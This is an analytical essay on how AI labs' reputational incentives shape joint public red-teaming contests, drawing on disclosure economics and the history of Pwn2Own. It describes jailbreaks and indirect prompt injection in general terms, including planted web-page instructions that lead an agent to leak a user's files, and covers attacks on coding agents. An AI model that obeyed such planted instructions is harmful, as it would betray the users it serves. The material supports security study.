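# Reputational incentives when rival labs' AI models are publicly attacked together

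## How a joint public attack changes what a lab gains and loses

From 16 to 27 November 2026, members of the public competed to break 24 AI models from rival companies in a contest called Hazard Hunt. Gray Swan, the Pittsburgh security company that ran the contest, publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The share of players' messages that succeeded ranged from 0.3 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

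Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In a public red-teaming event, outsiders try to make AI models misbehave, under set rules and usually for prizes. Hazard Hunt was also a joint event, meaning that participants attacked the products of several competing companies under the same rules. Makers of web browsers and antivirus software have faced joint events for many years, but such events are much newer for labs, the companies that build the leading AI models.

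Players in these events use two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the model reads to make it act against its operator or its user, who is often the victim. The injection is "indirect" when the instruction is in outside material, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) gives a web page and a forum post as typical examples. Indirect prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that browse, run code or spend money on someone's behalf.

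Labs defend against both kinds of attack by training the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions, and by adding filters and monitors that inspect its inputs and outputs. The same model can therefore do well or badly depending on which filters and monitors are switched on.

The usual score is the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. Someone has to decide what counts as a success and how many tries the attacker gets. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, the head of safety at the AI company Cohere called red teaming of language models "super poorly defined". If attempts were independent, a model that fails on 2 per cent of them would fail at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*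 (2025) shows how much the success rate can vary with the method of counting. Participants in that contest made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a rate of roughly 3.4 per cent. On a selected subset, counted by type of misbehaviour instead of by attempt, ten queries were enough to bring the rate close to 100 per cent for most models.

### The four choices

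A lab that enters a joint public attack gets attack data that would be expensive to gather in-house, and some credit whatever its score. Taking part is also something a lab can advertise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the newer lab Reflection AI, announced that its model Beam was taking part in a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection. The report called the contest the "largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date", though Reflection had an interest in praising it as a co-sponsor. A lab that stays out may still appear in the results, because organisers can test a model that is on public sale without asking. Gray Swan, for example, runs new releases on its own benchmarks and publishes the results.

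If the lab enters, it has to choose which version of its model to submit. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that every model on the company's public platform is a "guardrailed" version, while its private contests sometimes use models without guardrails. Even with guardrails, a lab could enter the product exactly as customers get it, a build with stricter filters, or the best scorer among many candidates, whose score will tend to reflect luck as well as strength.

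When a contest is repeated, labs can prepare for it. The indirect prompt injection contest that Beam's developers describe is one example. Gray Swan held it in the last quarter of 2025, then in the first quarter, April, June, July and August of 2026. Its scenarios test whether an attacker can make a model leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money while the model is coding, operating a computer or calling software tools. After several rounds, a lab has a fair idea of what the next will look like. It can train against the attacks it expects, or put the same effort into attacks nobody has tried yet.

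The last choice concerns publication, and a lab rarely makes it alone. Organisers may hide the models' names from players, from readers, or from both. Gray Swan hides them during play and prints them in the results. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, the labs had agreed to terms that kept the models anonymous to players, and CyberScoop expected that under those terms the final report would not compare them. Organisers can also publish scores with the models' names but send the details of the attacks only to the lab concerned. In its private contests, Gray Swan has participants sign nondisclosure agreements. A lab can also publish results itself in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and risks at release.

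### Why the comparison matters

If a researcher shows that one company's assistant will send a user's files to a stranger when a web page contains instructions to do so, that company faces a scandal and has to answer for it. If the researcher shows the same flaw in every assistant on the market, the company's product is just as unsafe, but the story is now about an immature technology, and no single company has much to explain. When the results are published as a ranking and some assistants do much worse than others, the story becomes the difference between rivals.

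The results of one contest can support either of the last two stories. In the contest, which Gray Swan reported in March 2026, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Dziemian (2026), announcing the outcome for Gray Swan in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, wrote that "no model came out clean", which is accurate and supports the industry-problem story. The paper on the same contest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), also gives attack success rates per attempt for named models, from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, told both stories. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one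 successful attack on every model, then stresses that the models "differed sharply" and that such comparisons can help users decide which to adopt.

Journalists have an obvious reason to prefer stories about the gap between labs. When Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report on how often models cheat at their tasks, the headline singled out OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models as far less likely to do it. Cheating on tasks is different from giving way to an attacker, but journalists can be expected to treat any ranking the same way. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI opened *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by reporting that two named models had withstood attack and two others had been broken for under $300 each. Headlines are decent evidence of what a lab's communications staff will be dealing with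 the next morning, but weak evidence of what customers will buy.

In a joint attack, a lab's reward depends on its rivals' scores. A lab that cuts its attack success rate from 6 per cent to 4 has made a better product, but it drops to the bottom of the table if its rivals have meanwhile gone from 6 to 2. A lab whose model is broken can also look good if its rivals do worse. Fredrikson told Kahn that in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, players could jailbreak models from every vendor. Open-source models from Chinese labs often fell within minutes, while those from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. A model that an outsider can break within a day would embarrass its lab if tested alone, but the lab's spending looks worthwhile when another model lasts only ten minutes.

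### When silence starts to look bad

One might expect from this that only the likely winners would ever turn up. Economists have a well-known argument that nearly everybody will.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that holds anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since the buyer assumes the lowest number that a claim allows, the seller does best to state the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a matching result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the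 buyer assumes that any facts left out are unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how disclosure spreads among many firms. The firm with the best news discloses it. People can then infer that any firm still silent doesn't have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on. This is usually called unravelling.

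To illustrate the argument, suppose three labs would have attack success rates of 2, 4 and 6 per cent in an event, all counted per attempt with the same number of attempts. Each lab knows its own rate. Buyers know the three rates but not which lab has which. They are more charitable than the buyers in Grossman's model, because they assume that an absent lab's rate is the average for all the absent labs. A lab's gain from entering is the number of percentage points by which entering lowers buyers' estimate of its rate.

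| Labs still absent | Rate buyers assume for each | Who enters next | Gain from entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 6 per cent | 4 per cent | the 2 per cent lab | 2 points |
| 4 and 6 per cent | 5 per cent | the 4 per cent lab | 1 point |
| 6 per cent | 6 per cent | nobody needs to | 0 points |

The weakest lab never enters, but buyers know its rate anyway because it is the only one missing. The 4 per cent lab had no reason to enter at the start, when buyers already assumed its rate was 4 per cent. It entered because the best lab had left the silent group.

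Suppose each lab also loses the equivalent of 1.5 points by entering, perhaps through engineers' time, a sponsorship fee, or bad publicity when strangers post their successful attacks. The 2 per cent lab still enters, since it gains 2 points and loses 1.5. The 4 per cent lab would gain 1 point and lose 1.5, so it stays out, and the process stops there. Buyers assume a rate of 5 per cent for both absent labs, which is too high for the 4 per cent lab and too low for the 6 per cent lab. If the loss from entering is below 1 point, the two better labs enter and buyers can work out every lab's rate. If it is between 1 and 2 points, only the best lab enters. Above 2 points, no lab enters, even though the worst lab's rate is three times the best lab's.

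So the argument fails under modest frictions, and cost is only one of them. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a lab that must sign up weeks before a contest may have little idea how it will do against thousands of strangers. If none of the three labs knows anything about its own rate, each expects to be at 4 per cent whether it enters or stays away, absence reveals nothing, and any cost keeps everyone out. The argument holds again if labs can withdraw after seeing their scores, but only if outsiders know who took part. Milgrom states that the result needs a buyer who can tell when the seller is holding something back. He leaves aside the case in which the buyer cannot verify how much data the seller has, which is the position outsiders are in when a lab enters quietly, does badly and withdraws quietly.

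Buyers may also ignore which labs are missing. If they keep assuming 4 per cent for any lab they have not seen tested, the 2 per cent lab still gains by entering, the 4 per cent lab neither gains nor loses, and the 6 per cent lab looks two points better than it is for as long as it stays out. The whole argument therefore depends on how many customers ask which labs are missing from a table of results, which neither proof establishes.

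Anonymity stops the process. If the organiser publishes the results 2, 4 and 6 without names, buyers have no reason to change their opinion of any lab. The weakest lab can take part without hurting its reputation, but the strongest gets no credit for doing well. Offering anonymity therefore attracts the labs with the most to hide, but gives the best ones less reason to take part.

A lab may also not know what its audience wants to hear, an obstacle discussed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A bank may read a very low jailbreak rate as security, while a novelist may read it as a sign that the model refuses too much. When both are in the audience, it can be safer for the lab to say nothing.

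Milgrom's paper also considers a seller who has N pieces of evidence and a buyer who can absorb only k of them, with k smaller than N. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer is not fooled, because they assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. But the buyer can make this inference only if they know the seller had more evidence. Someone reading a launch announcement with three security scores may not know whether the lab ran three tests or thirty.

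### Effort goes where the score is

Disclosure theory treats quality as fixed and predicts who will reveal it. Labs can also change the quality of their models before a joint public attack, and they can change some aspects of it without changing others.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a worker has several duties and an employer can measure only some of them. Its best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covers. In the model, the worker has limited attention, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The case for rewarding a measurable task therefore gets weaker as the competing tasks get harder to measure, and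 sometimes the best contract is a flat wage. A footnote describes a 1989 case in which a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own rating.

A small formula carries the point over to joint events. Let K be a model's resistance to known attacks, meaning the percentage it withstands of the kinds the event is known to use, and let N be its resistance to new ones. Give the two equal weight:

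true robustness R = (K + N) / 2

event score S = K

Suppose a lab has ten weeks of engineering time before the event. For either kind of attack, each of the first five weeks of work adds one point of resistance, and each further week adds half a point. If the lab splits its time evenly, K and N both rise by 5, so the score and true robustness also rise by 5. If it spends all ten weeks on known attacks, K rises by 7.5 and N doesn't change, so the score rises by 7.5 but true robustness rises by only 3.75. Compared with the even split, the score gain is 50% larger and the real improvement is 25% smaller, but anyone who sees only the score will think the lab did better.

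The formula best fits a fixed list of attacks, so it is too harsh on real contests in one respect. Public events attract people who invent adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the particular model or defence in front of them, so part of N gets into the score. This is the main selling point of such contests. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues that fixed benchmarks with non-adaptive attacks give a false sense of security. Gray Swan sells adaptive testing, but CAISI, which does not, makes much the same case that models are increasingly robust to known static attacks and that evaluations have to keep changing to measure anything else. Organisers can also make preparation harder, which is why Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private.

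The formula also leaves out spillover. A defence built for last month's attacks may stop some of next month's, in which case N rises along with K and the loss shrinks. There is some reason to hope for this, since CAISI reports families of attacks that work across many models and scenarios. These attacks may work so widely because they exploit one shared weakness in how models follow instructions. A lab would raise both N and K by fixing such a weakness at the root, but not by merely teaching its model to recognise last month's wording. We cannot tell from the theory which approach labs actually take.

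The two bodies of theory also conflict. Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning supports publishing names and rankings, because a lab with a good score can get credit for it only if it is named. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning suggests caution about that credit, because the more a score is worth, the stronger a lab's incentive to work on the score itself. An anonymous event is roughly equivalent to the flat wage, since it gives a lab little reason to cram for the test or to take part at all.

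### What the incentives predict

Together, these arguments yield three predictions about labs in joint events. The first is that labs will overfit to an event, improving their models against the attacks it is known to use without improving them as much against new ones. This should be most visible when the same contest is repeated, and it can be measured by comparing how well the same model resists old and new attacks. A better score in the second year would not by itself show overfitting, because a model that had improved against attacks in general would also score better.

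Labs also have an incentive to submit selectively, by entering a version chosen or altered for the test or by withdrawing poor results, so that the score makes the product people use look better than it is. The important comparison is between the version in the contest and the version on sale. If a lab adds a new filter before an event and then ships it to every customer, the event has served its purpose.

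The third prediction is that labs will press for more or less disclosure depending on how they expect to rank. A lab that expects to lead should want names, rankings and early publication, and may publish its rivals' scores itself, while one that expects to trail should want anonymity, delay, or a report emphasising that every model had failures. Because rankings change with each new release, the same lab may argue for openness one year and discretion the next. This doesn't show that any particular lab has acted on these incentives. A company may skip a contest because its engineers are busy, and an organiser may withhold names to protect users from attacks that still work.

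## Pwn2Own and the economics of bug bounties

Web browser makers have faced joint events since 2007, so there is a much longer record of how they behave in them. The best known is Pwn2Own, which Dragos Ruiu, founder of the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, started to make a point about Apple. According to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*, the organiser's own history, many people at the time thought Apple's Mac OS X was far more secure than its competitors, and the contest drew attention to how insecure it was. Anyone who could take control of a laptop on display ("pwn" it, in hackers' slang) could take it home.

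The cash came from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys software flaws from the people who find them. ZDI offered $10,000 for any flaw used in the first contest and soon took over running it. HP owned ZDI in 2012 and 2013, and the security company Trend Micro owns it now. The podcast Darknet Diaries explains that ZDI's owner sells a product that monitors network traffic for attempts to exploit flaws, and that buying flaws helps the product detect more of these attempts. ZDI also reports the flaws to the software's makers free of charge.

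Contestants do nearly all the work beforehand. They look for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed, and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. At the contest they run the exploit against an up-to-date copy of the product. If it works, ZDI pays them and passes the details to the maker, which then has 90 days to release a fix before ZDI publishes the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. Security researchers call this process coordinated disclosure.

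These rules leave a vendor few of the choices an AI lab has. ZDI picks the targets. In 2013, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *HP's Pwn2Own hacking contest targets browsers, plug-ins*, every target ran in its default configuration with the latest patches, so no vendor could enter a specially hardened build. Vendors have still prepared for the contest, put up prize money and argued about the rules.

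### Who fell first

Press coverage of the early contests focused mostly on speed. In 2009 a contestant broke Apple's Safari in under two minutes, and in 2011 Safari and Microsoft's Internet Explorer both fell on the first day. In January 2012 Aaron Portnoy, who managed the security research team at HP TippingPoint, the division that ran the contest, complained about "sensationalist headlines" such as "Mac hacked in three seconds", which he thought misrepresented the research (Kerner, 2012, *Pwn2Own 2012 Set to Deliver More Browser Vulns*). His complaint was fair, because the time on stage shows only how long a finished program takes to run, not whether the contestant spent two days or six months writing it.

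Luck also mattered, because a random draw decided who could make an attempt and only one contestant could win each target. If five researchers each brought a different way into Firefox, four went home without showing theirs, and Portnoy said those flaws went unfixed.

Surviving Pwn2Own was no more informative about a browser's security than being broken there. In 2011 Google offered a prize to anyone who could break its Chrome browser, and nobody collected it because, according to Trend Micro's history, nobody tried. Google still wrote the next year of Chrome's "leading track record in past competitions". A browser can go unbroken because it is very strong or because the prize is too small for the work involved, and a results table looks the same in both cases. The same problem arises with any AI model that few players attack.

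For 2012 the organisers replaced the draw with a points system. eWeek's *HP TippingPoint Zero Day Initiative Modifies Pwn2Own Rules* describes how contestants collected points over three days, with prizes of $60,000, $30,000 and $15,000 for the three highest totals. The new rules failed to calm the press. Chrome's good reputation had made the French security firm VUPEN more determined to attack it. VUPEN had noticed the previous year's headlines about Chrome, and its chief, Chaouki Bekrar, said the firm wanted Chrome "to be the first to fall this year". Chrome did fall first, and Datamation reported it under the title *Google Chrome the First Browser Hacked at Pwn2Own 2012*. Bekrar also called Chrome's defences the most secure of their kind.

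### Google leaves and comes back

The 2012 dispute was over what winners had to disclose. Chrome runs the code in web pages inside a sandbox, a confined process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker needs one flaw to take over that process and at least one more to escape it. The escape is harder, and it may work again with a different first flaw, so an attacker who has one has good reason to keep it secret.

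Google had planned to add $20,000 to that year's Pwn2Own prizes. It withdrew on 27 February, explaining in *Pwnium* (2012) that the new rules explicitly let contestants enter without revealing full exploits, or even all the flaws they had used, to vendors. Winners in earlier years had handed over everything. Google said it learned most from complete exploits, because they showed its engineers how to strengthen the sandbox and the automated tests as well as which flaw to fix.

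Google then set up its own contest, Pwnium, at the same conference, with up to $1 million in rewards. A full exploit using only flaws in Chrome earned $60,000. One that combined a Chrome flaw with flaws in other software earned $40,000, and one that used no Chrome flaws at all earned $20,000. Contestants had to submit the whole exploit to Google before anyone else saw it.

The organisers disputed Google's account. Portnoy told Kerner, in *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?*, that "affected vendors always receive full details for vulnerabilities discovered during the Pwn2Own contest". Both sides could be right, since a vendor might get full details of the flaw that ZDI had bought while the contestant kept the sandbox escape. ZDI defended this arrangement on grounds of price. Its reply, as quoted by a reader in Tom's Guide's *Pwn2Own Host Responds to Google's Departure*, said that requiring contestants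 to disclose the escape would leave the contest without competitors. ZDI doubted that even its whole prize fund of $105,000 would buy a sandbox escape, and thought it "incredibly unlikely that anyone will participate" for Google's $60,000.

Evidence on this came within two weeks. Pwnium attracted two full exploits and paid out $120,000, and Google protected users against each exploit within 24 hours of the report, according to *Pwnium* (Evans and McCoy, 2012). Chris Evans of the Chrome security team quoted ZDI's forecasts back at it with some satisfaction in a post on his personal blog, *$60k is more than enough to encourage disclosure of full exploits* (Scary Beast Security, 2012).

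However, ZDI was right about the best-known seller, VUPEN, which declined to enter Pwnium, broke Chrome at Pwn2Own instead and kept its sandbox escape to itself. *Vupen says they wouldn't sell 'sandbox escape' details to Google* (l33tdawg, 2012) reports that VUPEN would not have sold the escape to Google for even $1 million. VUPEN collected $60,000 and a great deal of publicity for the flaw it did give up, which was about to become worthless. Evans added that this flaw was in Adobe's Flash plug-in and that Adobe had already fixed it in the next version.

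Google's next steps fit its stated reason for leaving Pwn2Own better than a wish to avoid comparison with rival browsers. That motive is possible, since Pwnium did not include those browsers and its results could not be used to rank Chrome against them. But in January 2013, *Show off Your Security Skills* (Evans, 2013) announced that Google had worked with ZDI on new rules for Pwn2Own and would pay part of the winnings for all targets, including its competitors' products. A company trying to avoid comparison would be unlikely to do that. Pwnium moved on to Chrome OS, Google's operating system for laptops.

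The new rules required winners to hand over a working exploit and all its details, but contestants still came. *Java, Adobe Plug-Ins, Browsers All Fail to Survive Pwn2Own Contest* (Lemos, 2013) reported that they hacked all the major browsers and that ZDI paid $100,000 each for exploits of Chrome and Internet Explorer 10. VUPEN was among the winners, so even the firm that had refused to disclose its Chrome sandbox escape would hand over a complete exploit of another browser for enough money.

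The Chrome exploit combined a flaw in Chrome with one in the core of Microsoft Windows. Google fixed the Chrome flaw within 24 hours, and the new rules required the researchers to give the Windows flaw to Microsoft, as Evans (2013) pointed out in *Pwnium 3 and Pwn2Own Results*. Under the 2012 rules, they could have kept it to themselves. Evans also noted that recently added defences had protected Chrome OS from the attack, which is a small piece of evidence that general hardening can stop attacks its designers have not seen.

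A large annual prize also gives anyone who finds a good flaw in June a reason to withhold it until March. A commenter on Evans's blog post objected that Google's ordinary reward programme then paid around $3,000 for a sandbox escape, so nobody sane would report one there when $60,000 might be on offer the following spring. In 2014 the organisers faced the same complaint after ZDI and Google staff demonstrated flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's browsers for charity. Threatpost reported that experts were asking how long the staff had known about the flaws. The loudest critic was Portnoy, who had by then left for another firm. According to CIO's *Google scrubs Pwnium hack contest*, Google later replaced the Pwnium event with year-round rewards of up to $50,000 for similar exploits. A permanent reward gives researchers much less reason to wait.

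### Patches the day before

Vendors know the date too, and in 2017 several released security patches the day before the contest opened. Some entrants withdrew immediately because their exploits no longer worked. Gorenc (2017), writing for ZDI in *Pwn2Own 2017*, counted five more withdrawals over the next three days, along with two disqualifications and three failures. ZDI still bought 51 new flaws for $833,000. VMware, which makes software for running virtual computers, released two patches in the week before the contest after releasing none for several months. Microsoft patched its competing product, Hyper-V, but nobody attacked it.

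Gorenc was praising his own event when he called the contest an "annual forcing function for vendors", and some of the patch timing has a more ordinary explanation. Microsoft releases its security patches on the second Tuesday of every month, and the 2017 contest opened the day after one of those Tuesdays. VMware's two patches are harder to explain by the calendar, so they are better evidence that the contest changed a vendor's behavior, although they come from one company in one year.

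Releasing a patch just before the contest benefits customers, though it looks like gaming to contestants because it can wipe out weeks of their work and spare the vendor a bad headline. The patch goes to every customer, so the product that survives the contest is the one people use. The vendor also has no list of the flaws contestants will bring, so it can only fix those it has found or heard about, which its customers would want anyway. If fear of a public defeat makes a company fix them in March instead of June, the contest is serving its purpose.

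The contest could still delay fixes or leave flaws unreported. A vendor might finish a fix in January and hold it until the eve of the contest to cause the most disruption, leaving customers exposed for two months. VMware issued two patches after months of silence, but the dates alone do not show whether it hurried or had been waiting. Some exploits also chain several flaws together. If a patch closes one, the contestant withdraws, and the vendor may never hear about the others.

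Gorenc reported that some contestants had sent flaws to vendors before the contest, hoping that a patch would break a competitor's exploit. This also helped users, since the vendor got a real flaw to fix. Later that year, ZDI began deducting points from contestants who withdrew from its mobile contest.

Training a model to refuse known prompts differs from patching software. A software flaw is a particular mistake in the code, such as a missing check on the length of an input, and adding the check stops every exploit that relied on its absence. A language model has no equivalent line of code to correct. If a lab trains it to refuse 500 prompts from last year's contest, the model may learn what those prompts have in common, or it may only learn to recognise their wording. In the second case, an attacker can rephrase a prompt without having to find a new weakness. Rerunning the 500 prompts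 would not show which the model had learned, because it would get a perfect score either way.

The difference is one of degree, because software patches can also be too narrow. Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, reviewed the 18 zero-days that attackers were known to have used in the first half of 2022. *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far* (2022) reports that at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In some of those cases, the vendor had blocked the first exploit's route but left the underlying mistake in place, which is the software version of overfitting to an event. Google argued for full exploits partly to prevent this, since engineers who can see a whole attack can defend against similar ones.

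### Publicity, rivals and the speed of repair

Contest stories can show that vendors sometimes hurry, but economists have measured how much difference publicity makes across many flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) combined records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates flaw reports, with the public database SecurityFocus. For each flaw, they looked at how long the vendor took to release a patch and whether the flaw had become public in the meantime. They estimated the chance that a vendor that had not yet released a patch would do so at any given moment.

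Disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day by nearly two and a half. For example, if a vendor has a 1 per cent daily chance of patching a flaw while it is secret, the patch takes 100 days on average. If publication raises that chance to 2.5 per cent, the patch takes an average of 40 days from then on. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. The main result held in a second dataset.

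Publication tells customers that the vendor has left a hole open, which may embarrass the vendor, but it also tells criminals where the hole is. Even a vendor with no concern for its reputation would have reason to hurry once attacks on its customers became more likely. The study measures the two effects together, so it cannot show how much of this result comes from embarrassment. Disclosure was also not random, so the flaws that became public may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture.

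*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang, 2010) bears more directly on joint events. Different companies often use the same code or technical standard, so one flaw can appear in many products. A flaw in every product on the market embarrasses no single company, so vendors might feel less pressure to fix it. To test how vendors behave, the study compared flaws by how many vendors shared them, and it separated direct rivals from companies that sold to different markets.

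Vendors patched faster when more rivals shared the flaw. They also patched faster when more companies outside their market shared it, which competition for customers cannot explain. A likely reason is that the first company to release a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, so the others have to follow soon after. Sharing a flaw with competitors therefore seems to have increased the pressure on vendors to patch, but the same may not be true of AI labs. A software vendor that sees a rival's patch knows roughly what to fix and can usually fix it in weeks. When an attack works on several AI models, competitors have nothing comparable to copy from one lab's improved training.

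Bounties pay for the same work. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of the reward programmes for Chrome and Firefox. The two programmes paid out almost the same total but had different results.

| Programme | Total paid | Rewards | Average reward | Share of patched flaws in security advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
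| Chrome | about $580,000 | 501 | about $1,160 | 28 per cent |
| Firefox | about $570,000 | 190 | about $3,000 | 24 per cent |

The Firefox and Chrome bug bounty programmes each cost less than $200,000 a year and brought in about a quarter of the flaws that the browser's makers patched and announced. The study concluded that this compared well with the cost of hiring full-time researchers. Firefox paid a fixed sum, while Chrome usually paid little but occasionally paid a lot. Chrome got more than two and a half times as many reports for about the same money. Its lottery-like payments may have attracted more people, but the comparison does not prove this, because the two browsers had different code and different numbers of flaws to find.

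Pwnium's $60,000 prize was about 50 times Chrome's average reward. Most of the difference paid for extra work, since a researcher could earn the ordinary reward by reporting a flaw without showing how to exploit it. Some of it compensated researchers for not selling to private buyers. Lemos noted in 2013 that these buyers, most often governments, paid much more than programmes such as ZDI's, and that Pwn2Own's top prizes were only beginning to approach what those buyers paid. A researcher who sells to a government gives up the publicity, and the vendor never learns of the flaw.

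Rewards also have to rise as a product improves. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) studied public bounty programmes and found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same product falls faster than rewards can reasonably rise to compensate. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remain. In 2024, organisers tried a bounty on a single language model, and a permanent one would probably run into the same difficulty.

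The price of a successful attack is in some ways a better measure of security than a ranking. If a vendor's $100,000 reward goes unclaimed for a year, the vendor learns something about its security even if no competitor took part, provided that capable people knew about the reward and wanted the money. Chrome's untested record in 2011 shows why that condition matters. FAR.AI used a similar measure when it put a price on breaking AI models.

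### Deadlines without a contest

Google's Project Zero puts vendors under pressure all year round. Since it started in 2014, it has given them 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, whether or not a patch exists. It has softened these terms over the years, and since 2021 a vendor that releases a fix in time gets another 30 days before the technical details appear, so that users can install the patch.

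*A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (Schoen, 2022) covers 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero reported to vendors under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 93.4 per cent of them, and the average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, against about 80 three years earlier. These figures are impressive, but with no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, they don't show how much the deadline contributed. Companies were also getting better at releasing updates for other reasons, and they may treat a report from Google's best-known security team faster than one from a stranger. Project Zero often reports on Google's competitors, which gives them grounds for suspicion, though it holds Google's own products to the same deadline.

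In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Tim Willis's *Policy and Disclosure* (2025) explains that the announcement names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and of the 90-day deadline, but the team withholds technical details until later. Willis was mainly concerned with delays further down the supply chain, where one company fixes a component and the makers of products containing it take months to pass the fix on.

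The trial also gives customers what Milgrom's buyers need, a way to tell when a seller is withholding information. A customer can now see that a vendor has known about an unspecified flaw for 60 days and has released nothing. But the early notice also tells attackers which product to search. Even ordinary coordinated disclosure does not stop criminals from exploiting flaws. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) acknowledged that attackers later exploited the SharePoint flaws that contestants had demonstrated the year before.

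### AI products as targets

Pwn2Own added an AI category in May 2025, at a new contest in Berlin. ZDI bought 28 zero-days there, seven of them in AI products. Those seven included flaws in the Redis database and the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use Nvidia's graphics chips.

In May 2026 ZDI divided the category into four: databases for AI applications, coding agents, programs for running models on one's own computer, and Nvidia products. For coding agents, which are AI tools that write and run software for their users, ZDI chose what Childs called "the most popular choices", including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. In the announcement, ZDI thanked Amazon's cloud business as the event's partner and did not mention any sponsorship by the agents' makers.

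Contestants had to make an agent do something dangerous during a common task by giving it material they controlled, such as a web page or a code repository. The rules excluded jailbreaks of the model and any output that did not cross a security boundary. Contestants therefore mostly attacked the software around the model: the permissions it had, the tools it could call and the questions it showed the user. Engineers can patch most flaws of this kind as they would other software bugs.

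TrendAI, the organiser's parent company, counted 13 AI targets in *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), ten of which contestants attempted. The daily results in Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) give the following totals for coding agents.

| Product | Attempts | Worked, with a new flaw | Worked, but flaw already known | Failed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
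| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Anthropic Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | $70,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |

Ten of the eleven attempts worked on stage. Each of the three companies could cite a favorable result. Nobody demonstrated a wholly new flaw in Anthropic's products, although every attack on them succeeded. OpenAI's agent was the only one to withstand an attempt, but contestants also demonstrated the most new flaws in it. ZDI paid out the least for attacks on Cursor, but only two teams tried it. These results are a poor basis for a ranking, because contestants chose their targets, spent weeks preparing and attacked in an order set by lot. A team whose flaw duplicates an earlier team's gets less money and no credit for a discovery, even if it found the flaw first.

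In one of the attacks on Codex and one on Claude Code, the contestant used a flaw that the vendor already knew about. Neither vendor had fixed the flaw by the day of the contest, although ZDI had published the date two months before. In 2017, by contrast, vendors patched flaws on the eve of the contest. Two cases are too few to say whether the labs cared less about the contest or hadn't had enough time.

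Frequent updates can have much the same effect as a patch just before the contest. TrendAI singled out Ollama, a program for running models at home, as a difficult target because its developers update it so often that weeks of work may fail on the latest version. One team still broke it using two flaws, one of which was already known but unpatched.

Prizes for AI products were still modest. The first team to break Codex earned $40,000, and Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* lists the same sum for Claude Code. Breaking the Nvidia Container Toolkit earned $50,000. Breaking Microsoft's Exchange email server earned $200,000, according to Childs, and a sandbox escape in its Edge browser earned $175,000. The gap could mean that coding agents are easier to break or that ZDI's customers worry about them less. TrendAI leaned towards the first explanation for the agents. It traced the problems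 in all three to similar causes: older developer tools with more powers than an agent should have, and agents that ask users to approve risks they cannot judge.

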